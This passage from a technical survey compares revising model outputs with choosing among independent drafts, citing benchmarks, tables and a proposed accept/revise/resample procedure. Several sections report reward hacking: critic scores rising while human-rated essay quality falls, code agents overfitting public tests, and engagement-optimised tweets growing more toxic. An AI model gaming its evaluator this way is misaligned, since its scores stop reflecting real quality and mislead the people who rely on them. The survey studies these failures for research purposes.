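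The scoring also assumed a perfect filter. Ten attempts counted as a success if any one of them was right, although a user would still have to identify the right one. The long attempt had the same advantage because the model could submit many answers and was scored on the best. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it.

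Part of the study tests outside feedback in its simplest form. In one condition, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct (or its score, on HealthBench). In the other, they learned only that the system had saved their answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points with the correctness signal and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. The signal made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro let models run code and see the results, so the correctness signal adds less there than on an exam question.

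### Refining reward functions

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing the baseline that MOOSE lacks, because it compares refining directly with best-of-three. In its experiments, a simple learning program had to solve puzzles on a grid, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. The program earned a reward only for finishing, which almost never happens by chance, so Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a *reward function*, code that also rewards progress along the way.

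A bad reward function can do harm. In one case, Claude rewarded every step forward, and the program learned to walk in circles collecting rewards.

In the refining version, the program practised with Claude's function for 500 rounds of the puzzle. Simple rule-based checks then tested for known problems, such as a high reward with few puzzles solved, and Claude rewrote the function using the results and the diagnosis. After at most three trials, the program trained for 3,000 more rounds. Best-of-three had the same total limit of 4,500 practice rounds. Claude wrote three functions independently, and the program tried each for 500 rounds, then trained fully with the best one.

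Another version refined the function using only the trial results, with no diagnosis or description of common mistakes. The table shows the share of puzzles solved at the end of training, averaged over about ten runs.

| Method | DoorKey (8×8 grid) | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function, no trial | 58.3% | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| Best of three functions | 92.3% | 60.1% | 24.3% |
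| Refining with results only | 68.6% | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Refining with results and diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% | 24.3% |

Refining with a diagnosis had the highest average on two puzzles and tied on the third, but the differences from best-of-three are uncertain. The lead was 26.6 points on KeyCorridor (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 54.8) and 5.3 points on DoorKey (−3.8 to 21.4). Ten runs are too few to measure the difference reliably when the same method solves nearly every puzzle in one run and almost none in another.

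In the third row, refining without a diagnosis did far worse than choosing among three independent functions, even though Claude saw the success rate and average reward from every trial. As with GPT-4.1's furniture layouts, scores alone were of little help in rewriting, but a filter can use them directly.

Filtering suits this task well because the drafts differ so much. On DoorKey, the standard deviation of results was 0.3 points across repeated training runs with one function, but 47.5 points across ten different functions from the same prompt. A short trial can easily separate the functions that work from those that don't, so even three drafts give a good chance of finding one that works.

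The advantage of refining also shrank when Claude received good advice from the start. The refining prompt had described common failures that the prompt for a single function left out. Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same advice and repeated the comparison with three models. This time the baseline was a single function, which is easier to beat than best-of-three.

| Model | DoorKey, one function | DoorKey, refined | KeyCorridor, one function | KeyCorridor, refined |
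|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Refining had the higher average in five of six cases, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Opus 5 on KeyCorridor came closest to a clear gain, with four runs improving and six staying the same. On DoorKey, DeepSeek had almost no room to improve. Part of the apparent benefit of feedback therefore came from advice that could have gone into the first prompt, much like the fixed rule that replaced MOOSE's past-feedback.

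### More candidates or more rounds

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the early test closest to MOOSE's task. Like CoLM, its system proposes general rules from particular facts, but the facts are examples that a program can check. In one task, the system is given lists of numbers before and after an unknown operation and has to identify the operation.

GPT-4 proposed either one rule or five. A program applied each rule to the examples and kept the rule that got the most right. If that rule still got some examples wrong, the system could show them to GPT-4, along with the correct outputs and the rule's outputs, and ask for a new rule. The process ran for either one round or up to three.

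The table shows the share of tasks in which the final rule was right on every new example:

| Method | Causes (ACRE) | Small grammars (MiniSCAN) | List operations | Grid puzzles (MiniARC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, one round | 45.0% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 3.8% |
| Five rules, one round | 48.0% | 70.0% | 52.4% | 9.2% |
| One rule, up to three rounds | 47.0% | 95.0% | 52.8% | 6.9% |
| Five rules, up to three rounds | 59.0% | 85.0% | 61.2% | 14.6% |

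The second row is filtering and the third is refining. They performed similarly on three tasks, but refining did much better on the grammars. The budgets were only roughly equal. Filtering had the advantage of five rules, while refining had at most three, but the refining prompts were longer because they included the failed examples.

The result for grammars fits the argument about outputs with many parts. A grammar consists of several rules that translate different words, and a failed example can show which rule is wrong, so that rule can be corrected without changing the rest. Adding candidates to the refining loop lowered the grammar score from 95% to 85%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that choosing the candidate with the best score on the given examples may have favoured grammars that overfitted those examples.

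Refining was less useful when the first rule was entirely wrong. Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to add exceptions to its rule instead of proposing a new one. In one case, it started with "remove the value 2" and changed this to removing 6 if the list contained a 6, and otherwise removing 2. Generating five new candidates instead gives the system five chances to start from a better idea.

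The checking program was essential. When GPT-4 applied and criticised its own rules instead, as in Self-Refine, it got none of the grammar tasks entirely right, even with five candidates and three rounds. MOOSE, which has no program to check its hypotheses, is closer to this weaker version.

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, matched budgets more carefully, by counting tokens. Their five numerically scored tasks included finding a short route through 100 cities and packing 26 circles into a square. In the parallel version, the model made independent changes to one starting solution and never saw its other attempts. They also built 12 sequential versions, in which the prompt included earlier solutions. These differed in the method for choosing those solutions and the instructions for using them.

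Sequential work usually gave better results than parallel work on the route problem and worse results on the circles. Some sequential versions beat the parallel one on every task, but which versions did so varied by task. With 12 sequential versions compared against two parallel prompts, one of the 12 could easily come first by luck, and a developer would not know in advance which one to use.

The solutions in the sequential versions also became more alike as the search went on, similar to GPT-4's tendency to patch its first rule. Rejecting new solutions too similar to old ones made the collection more varied but did not reliably improve the best score. Early scores predicted later success well, so Sakarvadia and colleagues spent the first part of the budget on parallel attempts and refined only the best of them. This raised the scores of three established systems by 2% to 21%.

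### Open-ended text

Majority voting, the strongest alternative to refining in mathematics, doesn't work for hypotheses because they almost never match word for word. A model could group the drafts by meaning and choose the largest group, but that group would probably contain the most obvious idea, and MOOSE is meant to produce ideas that nobody has had before.

Mirzaei accepts that self-criticism may do better on open-ended work, where the alternative might be to pick a draft at random. But a pipeline with checkers has a better alternative, which is to keep the draft they rate highest. *ModeX* (2026) proposes a way to choose among drafts of open-ended text without an evaluator. It includes Self-Refine as a baseline, but the budgets are unequal, because Self-Refine revises one output four times while the methods that choose among drafts could have as many as 16.

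On open-ended text, the closest result to a comparison of refining and filtering at equal compute comes from McFadyen and colleagues. They used HealthBench, where a model replies to medical conversations and a judge scores each reply against criteria written by physicians. In 78.4% of conversations, at least one of ten short attempts scored above the median of all attempts, compared with 50.1% for one long attempt. The short attempts were already ahead at a total of about 23,000 tokens. This large advantage for drawing more drafts assumes that the best reply can be picked without error, and a real judge would recover only part of it.

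*Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) covers the translation of ordinary mathematics into a language that a proof checker can read, which is a partly open-ended task. The checker can test whether a translation is formally valid, but other qualities require a judge. Drawing several drafts and keeping the best worked better for weaker models, while repeated self-refinement worked better for stronger ones such as GPT-5.4. Strong models may criticize drafts more accurately and spoil fewer good ones.

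*From Harm to Help* (2025), which scored open-ended answers with a language-model judge, also found that the effect of refining depends on model size. Refining reliably improved answers with a 14B model but often made them worse with 7B and 1.7B models. The paper attributes this to the lack of a clear signal about what needs correcting. However, it compared refining only with not refining, so, like the MOOSE experiments, it doesn't show whether refining works better than filtering at equal cost.

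For MOOSE itself, a rough calculation shows how good a filter would have to be. Suppose that experts' scores for different drafts on the same background follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the judge's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with the experts'. If the judge picks the best of four drafts, the expected gain in the experts' score is

$$\text{gain} \approx 1.03\,\rho\,\sigma$$

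where 1.03 is the average height, in standard deviations, of the highest of four random draws. Four rounds of feedback raised full MOOSE's novelty score by 0.46 in the experts' ratings. If $\sigma$ is one point, a filter needs a correlation of about 0.45 to match that. Bao and colleagues found no correlation above 0.35 between language models' ratings of hypotheses and scientists' ratings. At 0.35, the filter would gain about 0.36 points, somewhat less than refining did.

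The estimate is uncertain because Yang and colleagues do not report how much drafts for the same background varied. If the four drafts were similar, $\sigma$ would be smaller and the filter would gain less. But some of refining's 0.46-point gain may come from longer text, and the filter could match that gain more easily if its drafts were as long as the refined text.

Which method does better could also depend on whether GPT-4 or scientists score the outputs. In GPT-4's ratings, four rounds of feedback raised novelty by only 0.22 points on average. A filter that used GPT-4 as its judge would need a much weaker correlation with those ratings to match that gain, and GPT-4's ratings would probably agree with each other far better than with the scientists' ratings.

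## When to stop revising, and how refining and filtering are combined

A refining loop needs a rule for when to stop. MOOSE runs a fixed number of rounds. Extra rounds can damage parts of a draft that were right, raise the critic's scores without improving the draft, or change nothing and waste computation.

### Losing what was already right

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured the damage in long reports. They tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. For each question, experts had listed the points a good report should cover. A language model then judged whether each agent's report covered each point fully, partly or not at all.

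The agent then revised its report in response to one of three kinds of feedback. Content feedback was a request for one missing point, worded as a user might word it. Format feedback was a request for a change such as bullet points or a short summary. The third kind was only an instruction to reflect on the report and revise it. The *break rate* is the share of previously covered points whose score fell after the revision.

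| Agent | Break rate, content feedback | Break rate, format feedback | Break rate, "reflect and revise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The agents lost 16% to 28% of what they had covered, averaged over the three kinds of feedback. They made the requested changes with success rates mostly above 90%, but damaged other parts of the report. After content feedback, four of the five agents covered less than before on all three sets of questions, even though the feedback had named a missing point. Some of the loss may be noise, because a point counts as lost whenever the judge gives it a lower score the second time.

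Chen and colleagues tested four turns of revision on 75 questions, and the losses continued throughout. In the last turn, the agents still lost about 20% to 30% of the points they had already covered. They also undid their own earlier fixes. After its first revision, Sonar's report contained 90% of the points that the feedback had requested. Two revisions later, it contained 66% of all the points requested by then, although the earlier feedback was still in the prompt.

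Break rates fell when the feedback named several missing points at once. Turning the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan cut the break rate of OpenAI's agent from 29.6% to 16.1%, and giving the revision to a separate model cut it to 10.7%. But with the separate model, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 30.4 points, compared with 22.2 points without either change. None of the agents used a leading model of late 2026, so agents built on newer models may preserve more.

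Repeated revision can also make short outputs worse. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into HTML and revise each result seven times. The same model criticised each version without seeing the correct table. Of 476 financial tables, 41.6% ended up less accurate than the first version and 23.9% more accurate. On 272 tables from other documents, the gains and losses cancelled out.

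Kim repeated the loop with only a general request to improve the table. On the 99 tables that both runs completed, average accuracy fell by the same amount, so wrong criticism was not the main cause of the drop. An instruction to preserve the table's structure reduced severe losses but did not raise accuracy.

Keeping the highest-scoring version, as Self-Refine did for acronyms, worked badly on the financial tables because the judge often gave different versions the same score:

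| Version kept | Change in accuracy from the first version (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| The last | −0.020 |
| The highest-scoring, latest if tied | −0.018 |
| The highest-scoring, earliest if tied | −0.006 |
| The most accurate, if the pipeline could identify it | +0.019 |

Preferring the earlier version in a tie avoided most of the damage, but always keeping the first version would have been better. On the other documents, the tie-breaking rule gained 0.007. Kim also tried accepting a revision only if its score was higher by a set margin, but no margin improved on the first version in both collections.

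### Scores that rise while quality does not

In *reward hacking*, a system improves the score it receives without improving what the score is supposed to measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a practical sign of it. If $\hat q$ is the critic's score, $q$ is the quality according to an independent assessment, and $y_t$ is the draft after $t$ revisions, the sign is

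$$\hat q(y_{t+1}) > \hat q(y_t) \quad \text{and} \quad q(y_{t+1}) < q(y_t)$$

This does not catch every case, since the score can also rise while the quality stays the same.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in essay editing. The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one copy of a model judged each essay, giving scores and advice, and another copy rewrote it. Three human annotators then scored each version on the same scale from 1 to 10, without seeing the conversation that produced it.

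With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

The conversation itself seems to have inflated the judge's scores, perhaps because it showed that the author had followed the judge's advice. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that the judge and the author share blind spots because they are the same model. But they also had a fresh copy of the judge score each essay without the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. A shared blind spot should have inflated those scores too.

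Another result also suggests that the conversation contributes to the gap between the judge and the humans. The gap was clear when the judge and author could see the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. It is unclear why a mismatch should help, and each setting had only 23 essays. Having a fresh judge score each draft is a simpler precaution.

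*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues) describes a different problem, in which the loop achieves its goal but has harmful side effects. For example, rewriting tweets to attract more engagement also made them more toxic.

Judges outside the loop also did fairly well in a study of farming advice. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write recommendations for rice farmers from an analysis of 28 fields, then revise them ten times. Twelve crop scientists scored all eleven versions. The average score rose by about a third to a peak after three or four revisions, then fell and ended below that of the first draft. The advice got longer and began to discuss costs without any data on them.

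Fourteen language-model judges scored every criterion too high, by 1.4 to 2.3 points, but ranked the versions in much the same order as the scientists (correlations of 0.58 to 0.90). A pipeline could use a judge like this to detect when quality has peaked, even if the judge's scores are too high. The study followed one series of revisions for one farm, so the peak after three or four revisions is not a general rule.

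Tests can also lose their value if a loop optimises against them for long enough. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents repeatedly rewrote programs to score better on a public set of tests, and researchers also ran the programs on a hidden set. The public score rose without any gain on the hidden tests in 26.4% of runs after 10 steps and in 57.8% after 100. Some of this may be ordinary overfitting, where a program becomes too specialised to the examples used to improve it. A self-criticism step reduced the problem by 17 to 19 points in some settings and made it worse in others.

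### Stopping when a draft no longer changes

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, propose a rule that needs no judge. The pipeline revises a draft until a revision reproduces it exactly, then spends the remaining budget on new drafts:

1. The model writes four independent solutions to a question.
2. It revises each solution with a fixed prompt, which tells it to correct any errors, keep the rest, and copy the solution exactly if it needs no correction.
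3. If a revision differs from its input, the model revises it again.
4. If a revision is identical to its input, the pipeline records its answer as a vote and starts a new solution in its place.
5. When the budget runs out, the most frequent answer wins. A solution that was still changing contributes the answer from its last complete version.

An exact copy is a reliable sign that more rounds would be useless. The model always chooses its most probable next word when revising, so the same prompt always gives the same result. If $F(y)$ is the revision of $y$, then

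$$F(y) = y \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(F(y)) = F(y) = y$$

and so on for any number of rounds. The guarantee fails if the model chooses its words partly at random or if the prompt includes the round number or earlier drafts, because the next revision could then be different.

The "replay" in the name refers to a way to save time. A model normally writes a solution one token (a word or piece of a word) per step. Here, the model checks the old draft in blocks of 32 tokens and starts writing only where it would have chosen a different token. Confirming an unchanged solution of 512 tokens takes 17 steps instead of 513.

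The first revision changed nothing in 49% of cases. In those cases, a fixed schedule of four revisions would have repeated the same text three more times.

An unchanged draft may still contain errors, though. It only shows that this model makes no changes to the draft when given this prompt. If the model misses an error and copies the draft, it will miss the error in every later revision too.

Bilal and colleagues give an example in which revising did help. The question asks for the shape of the curve

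$$\left(\frac{x}{2}-3\right)^2 + y^2 = 10$$

An equation that can be rewritten as $(x-6)^2 + 4y^2 = 40$ describes an ellipse, because its two squared terms have different coefficients. One solution first identified the curve as a circle and kept that answer through two revisions. The third revision changed the answer to "ellipse", and the fourth reproduced the third exactly. A majority vote over 61 fresh solutions gave "circle" by 34 to 27, while a vote over the revised solutions gave "ellipse" by 13 to 5.

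Across whole benchmarks, the method did not beat voting. With equal computation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct did about as well with either method on MATH500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, but voting scored up to 7.3 points higher on the other two mathematics benchmarks. On LiveBench, a set of logic and spatial puzzles, voting scored higher with all five models tested there, by up to 20.4 points.

The MATH500 results show what each part of the method contributes. Each question had a budget of 800 trillion operations, enough for about 97 independent solutions.

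| Method | Accuracy | Budget used (trillions of operations) | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84.6% | 781 | none | none |
| Revise until unchanged, then start new drafts | 84.6% | 789 | 663 | 357 |
| Revise until unchanged, no new drafts | 81.5% | 381 | 300 | 234 |
| Four revisions of each draft, no new drafts | 81.7% | 268 | 173 | 96 |
| Criticise and correct in separate calls, then start new drafts | 83.1% | 793 | 244 | 258 |
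| Keep revising until the budget runs out | 59.0% | 793 | 218 | 278 |

Starting new drafts added 3.1 points. Revising also made more than one correct answer wrong for every two wrong answers it corrected, and the version with separate criticism made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected. The last method used random sampling and a prompt that changed between rounds, and its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew. It made only 60 more answers wrong than it corrected, far too few to explain the whole drop.

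The method's lead over voting tended to be larger when revisions repaired more answers relative to the number they broke, as the break-even condition for revising suggests. The correlation across models and benchmarks was 0.76. Where revisions broke more answers than they repaired, voting was better by 8.7 points on average.

Bilal and colleagues present speed as the main advantage. On part of MATH500, with half the budget, their method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for voting, at the same accuracy. But the voting method generated many of its solutions one after another, and with enough hardware it could generate them in parallel.

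A looser stopping rule may work better. Stopping as soon as the final answer stays the same, even if the wording has changed, leaves more budget for new drafts. On OlympiadBench, one of the benchmarks where voting was ahead, this rule raised accuracy by 2.2 points and closed the gap. In the ellipse example, however, it would have stopped after the first revision with "circle". With another model, Qwen3-8B, it also did worse on both AIME contests at the largest budget, although each contest has only 30 problems.

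### Choosing among several refinements

A pipeline can also filter the refinements themselves. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested this on summaries of posts from the website Reddit:

1. A GPT-3 model wrote a summary.
2. A person described its most important shortcoming.
3. The model wrote five refinements, each based on the post, the summary and the feedback.
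4. The same model judged, with five differently worded prompts, whether each refinement was an improvement that followed the feedback.
5. The pipeline kept the refinement with the highest average probability of "yes".

Human evaluators then compared the results with the first summaries:

| Method | Preferred to the first summary | Fixed the most important shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| One refinement, no feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
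| One refinement, with feedback | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five refinements, with feedback | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The standard errors for the preference figures are about two points, so the gain from feedback and the gain from selection could each be due to chance. The combined gain of almost ten points is much less likely to be. The last column is clearer evidence that feedback mattered, although even the best method failed to fix the main shortcoming 43% of the time.

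With selection, the full procedure takes 31 calls (one for the first summary, five for the refinements and 25 for the judgments) plus a person's time, while a single refinement takes two calls in total. Neither this comparison nor the MOOSE experiments included choosing the best of several fresh drafts.

Length may also have mattered here. In a separate test of ways to choose among the five refinements, evaluators preferred the model's choice to a random one 56% of the time. They preferred the longest refinement to a random one 65% of the time.

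### Refining from a summary of several drafts

Parallel-Distill-Refine draws several drafts first and refines them together. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, describe these steps (the Madaan who led the Self-Refine study is a different person):

1. The model writes several drafts in parallel, for example 16.
2. It condenses them into a short text. This can be a summary of where they agree and disagree, or a selection of the best drafts.
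3. It writes a smaller number of new drafts, reading only the question and the short text.
4. The pipeline repeats the condensing and redrafting, and the final round produces one answer.

The short text keeps the prompt from growing with every round. It also lets a correct step from one draft replace an error in another, which a vote on final answers cannot do.

With a budget of about 49,000 sequential tokens for each method, o3-mini scored 76.9% on AIME 2024 with one long attempt, 81.5% when it refined a single solution repeatedly, and 86.7% with Parallel-Distill-Refine. The budget counts only the tokens on the path to the final answer, so it measures waiting time and excludes the extra computation for the parallel drafts.

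When Madaan and colleagues counted all the tokens, Parallel-Distill-Refine lost its advantage over refining a single solution. With 442,000 tokens in total, it scored 90.6%, and refining a single solution for 17 rounds scored 90.4%. But Parallel-Distill-Refine needed only 172,000 sequential tokens, so it would give the answer much sooner.

The condensing step can also pass on mistakes. When Madaan and colleagues included only wrong drafts in the condensed text, accuracy dropped sharply, especially for o3-mini. The condensing method also affected accuracy. On AIME 2025, o3-mini scored 83.5% with a written summary and 72.1% with two randomly chosen drafts.

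*Learning to Refine* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared one round of this approach with voting on the same drafts. Each model read four of its own solutions and wrote a fifth. Models with at least 14 billion parameters tended to improve on voting more than smaller ones did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.4% with either method.

After training that included examples of refinement by a larger model, the 7B model scored 73.6%, compared with 71.1% for a vote over five solutions. Both methods take five calls, though the refining call also has to process the four earlier solutions. The trained model did much better than a vote when only one of the four solutions was right (60.2% against 18.8%). When all four were wrong, so that neither a vote nor a filter could succeed, it found the correct answer 5.9% of the time.

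### Using confidence to decide what to do next

*Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRefine, which uses a small neural network to choose after each attempt whether to stop, check the reasoning again or try a different approach. The network's input is the model's confidence, measured by how strongly the model favours a few possible next tokens over the rest and averaged within each of 16 stretches of the solution. If the network chooses to continue, the next prompt includes a short summary of the earlier attempts.

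The network learned from solutions that Jin and colleagues had already marked as right or wrong. Correct solutions tended to have higher confidence near the end, but wrong ones had slightly higher confidence at the start, so a rule based on early confidence would have been misleading.

CoRefine averaged about 2.7 attempts per problem. The table compares it with a majority vote over 20 solutions, both using DeepSeek-8B, on four contests. Each contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

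| Contest | CoRefine | Tokens (millions) | Vote of 20 | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 3.8 | 90.6% | 18.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 3.9 | 86.7% | 17.2 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 86.7% | 4.0 | 91.3% | 17.8 |
| HMMT 2025 | 81.3% | 7.3 | 72.6% | 17.4 |

CoRefine was clearly ahead on HMMT, the hardest contest, and behind on BRUMO. Jin and colleagues emphasise instead that CoRefine needs about 190 times fewer attempts than a vote over 512 solutions. But with this model, the vote over 512 did worse than the vote over 20 on three of the four contests, so most of its attempts were wasted. CoRefine's attempts also have to run in sequence, so using fewer tokens did not always save time. With Qwen3-32B, it took over a third longer than the vote over 20 on two contests.

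Jin and colleagues also measured how reliable the decision to stop was, using a version that explores several attempts in parallel. On 94 of 120 problems, the network gave a stop decision for at least half the attempts, and the final answer was right on 87 of those 94 (92.6%). This accuracy was 100% on AIME 2024 and 80% on HMMT. It may be somewhat lower on new problems, because the network was trained on data from a random 30% of the problems in the same four contests. High confidence, like an unchanged draft, is a reason to stop computation but does not guarantee a correct answer.

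### A procedure for one module

These results suggest a procedure for combining refining and filtering in a single module. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the limit of three revisions is only a starting point. Before using it, the developer should take some outputs of known quality and measure how often a rewrite repairs a bad draft and how often it spoils a good one. If revising does more harm than good, the pipeline should generate a new draft instead.

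1. Write a draft and check it, with a test or another outside source if possible.
2. **Accept** the draft if it passes. Do not ask for general improvements.
3. **Revise** the draft if it fails and the check gives a specific reason. Send all the objections together, and tell the module to leave everything else alone.
4. Check the revision with a judge that has not seen the conversation. Keep the revision only if it fixes a flaw without losing anything that was right. If the two versions seem equally good, keep the older one. Accept the version that remains if it passes, and otherwise revise it again.
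5. **Resample** if a revision changes nothing, if the same objection comes back, or after three revisions. Also resample if the check gave no specific reason. Do not show the module its old draft, but add any missing fact that the check revealed to the prompt.
6. **Discard** the drafts if the budget runs out before one passes and a bad output would do more harm than none. Otherwise, pass on the best draft with a note about its remaining flaw.

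Suppose the menu module $M_1$ has a budget of six calls, and each draft, revision or check takes one. Its first menu ends with walnut cake, and the check reports that one guest cannot eat nuts. $M_1$ replaces the cake with an almond tart, and the check reports the same problem. The module has now used four calls. The pipeline starts again with a prompt that rules out all nuts, including almonds. The new menu ends with lemon sorbet and passes the check on the sixth call.

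With a budget of only four calls, the pipeline would have had two menus with nuts and no calls left to write a third. It should then discard both and ask the host what to do, because the nuts could make a guest ill. If the only objection had been that the cake takes two hours to bake, the pipeline could have passed the menu along with a note, and $M_3$ could have allowed for the extra time.
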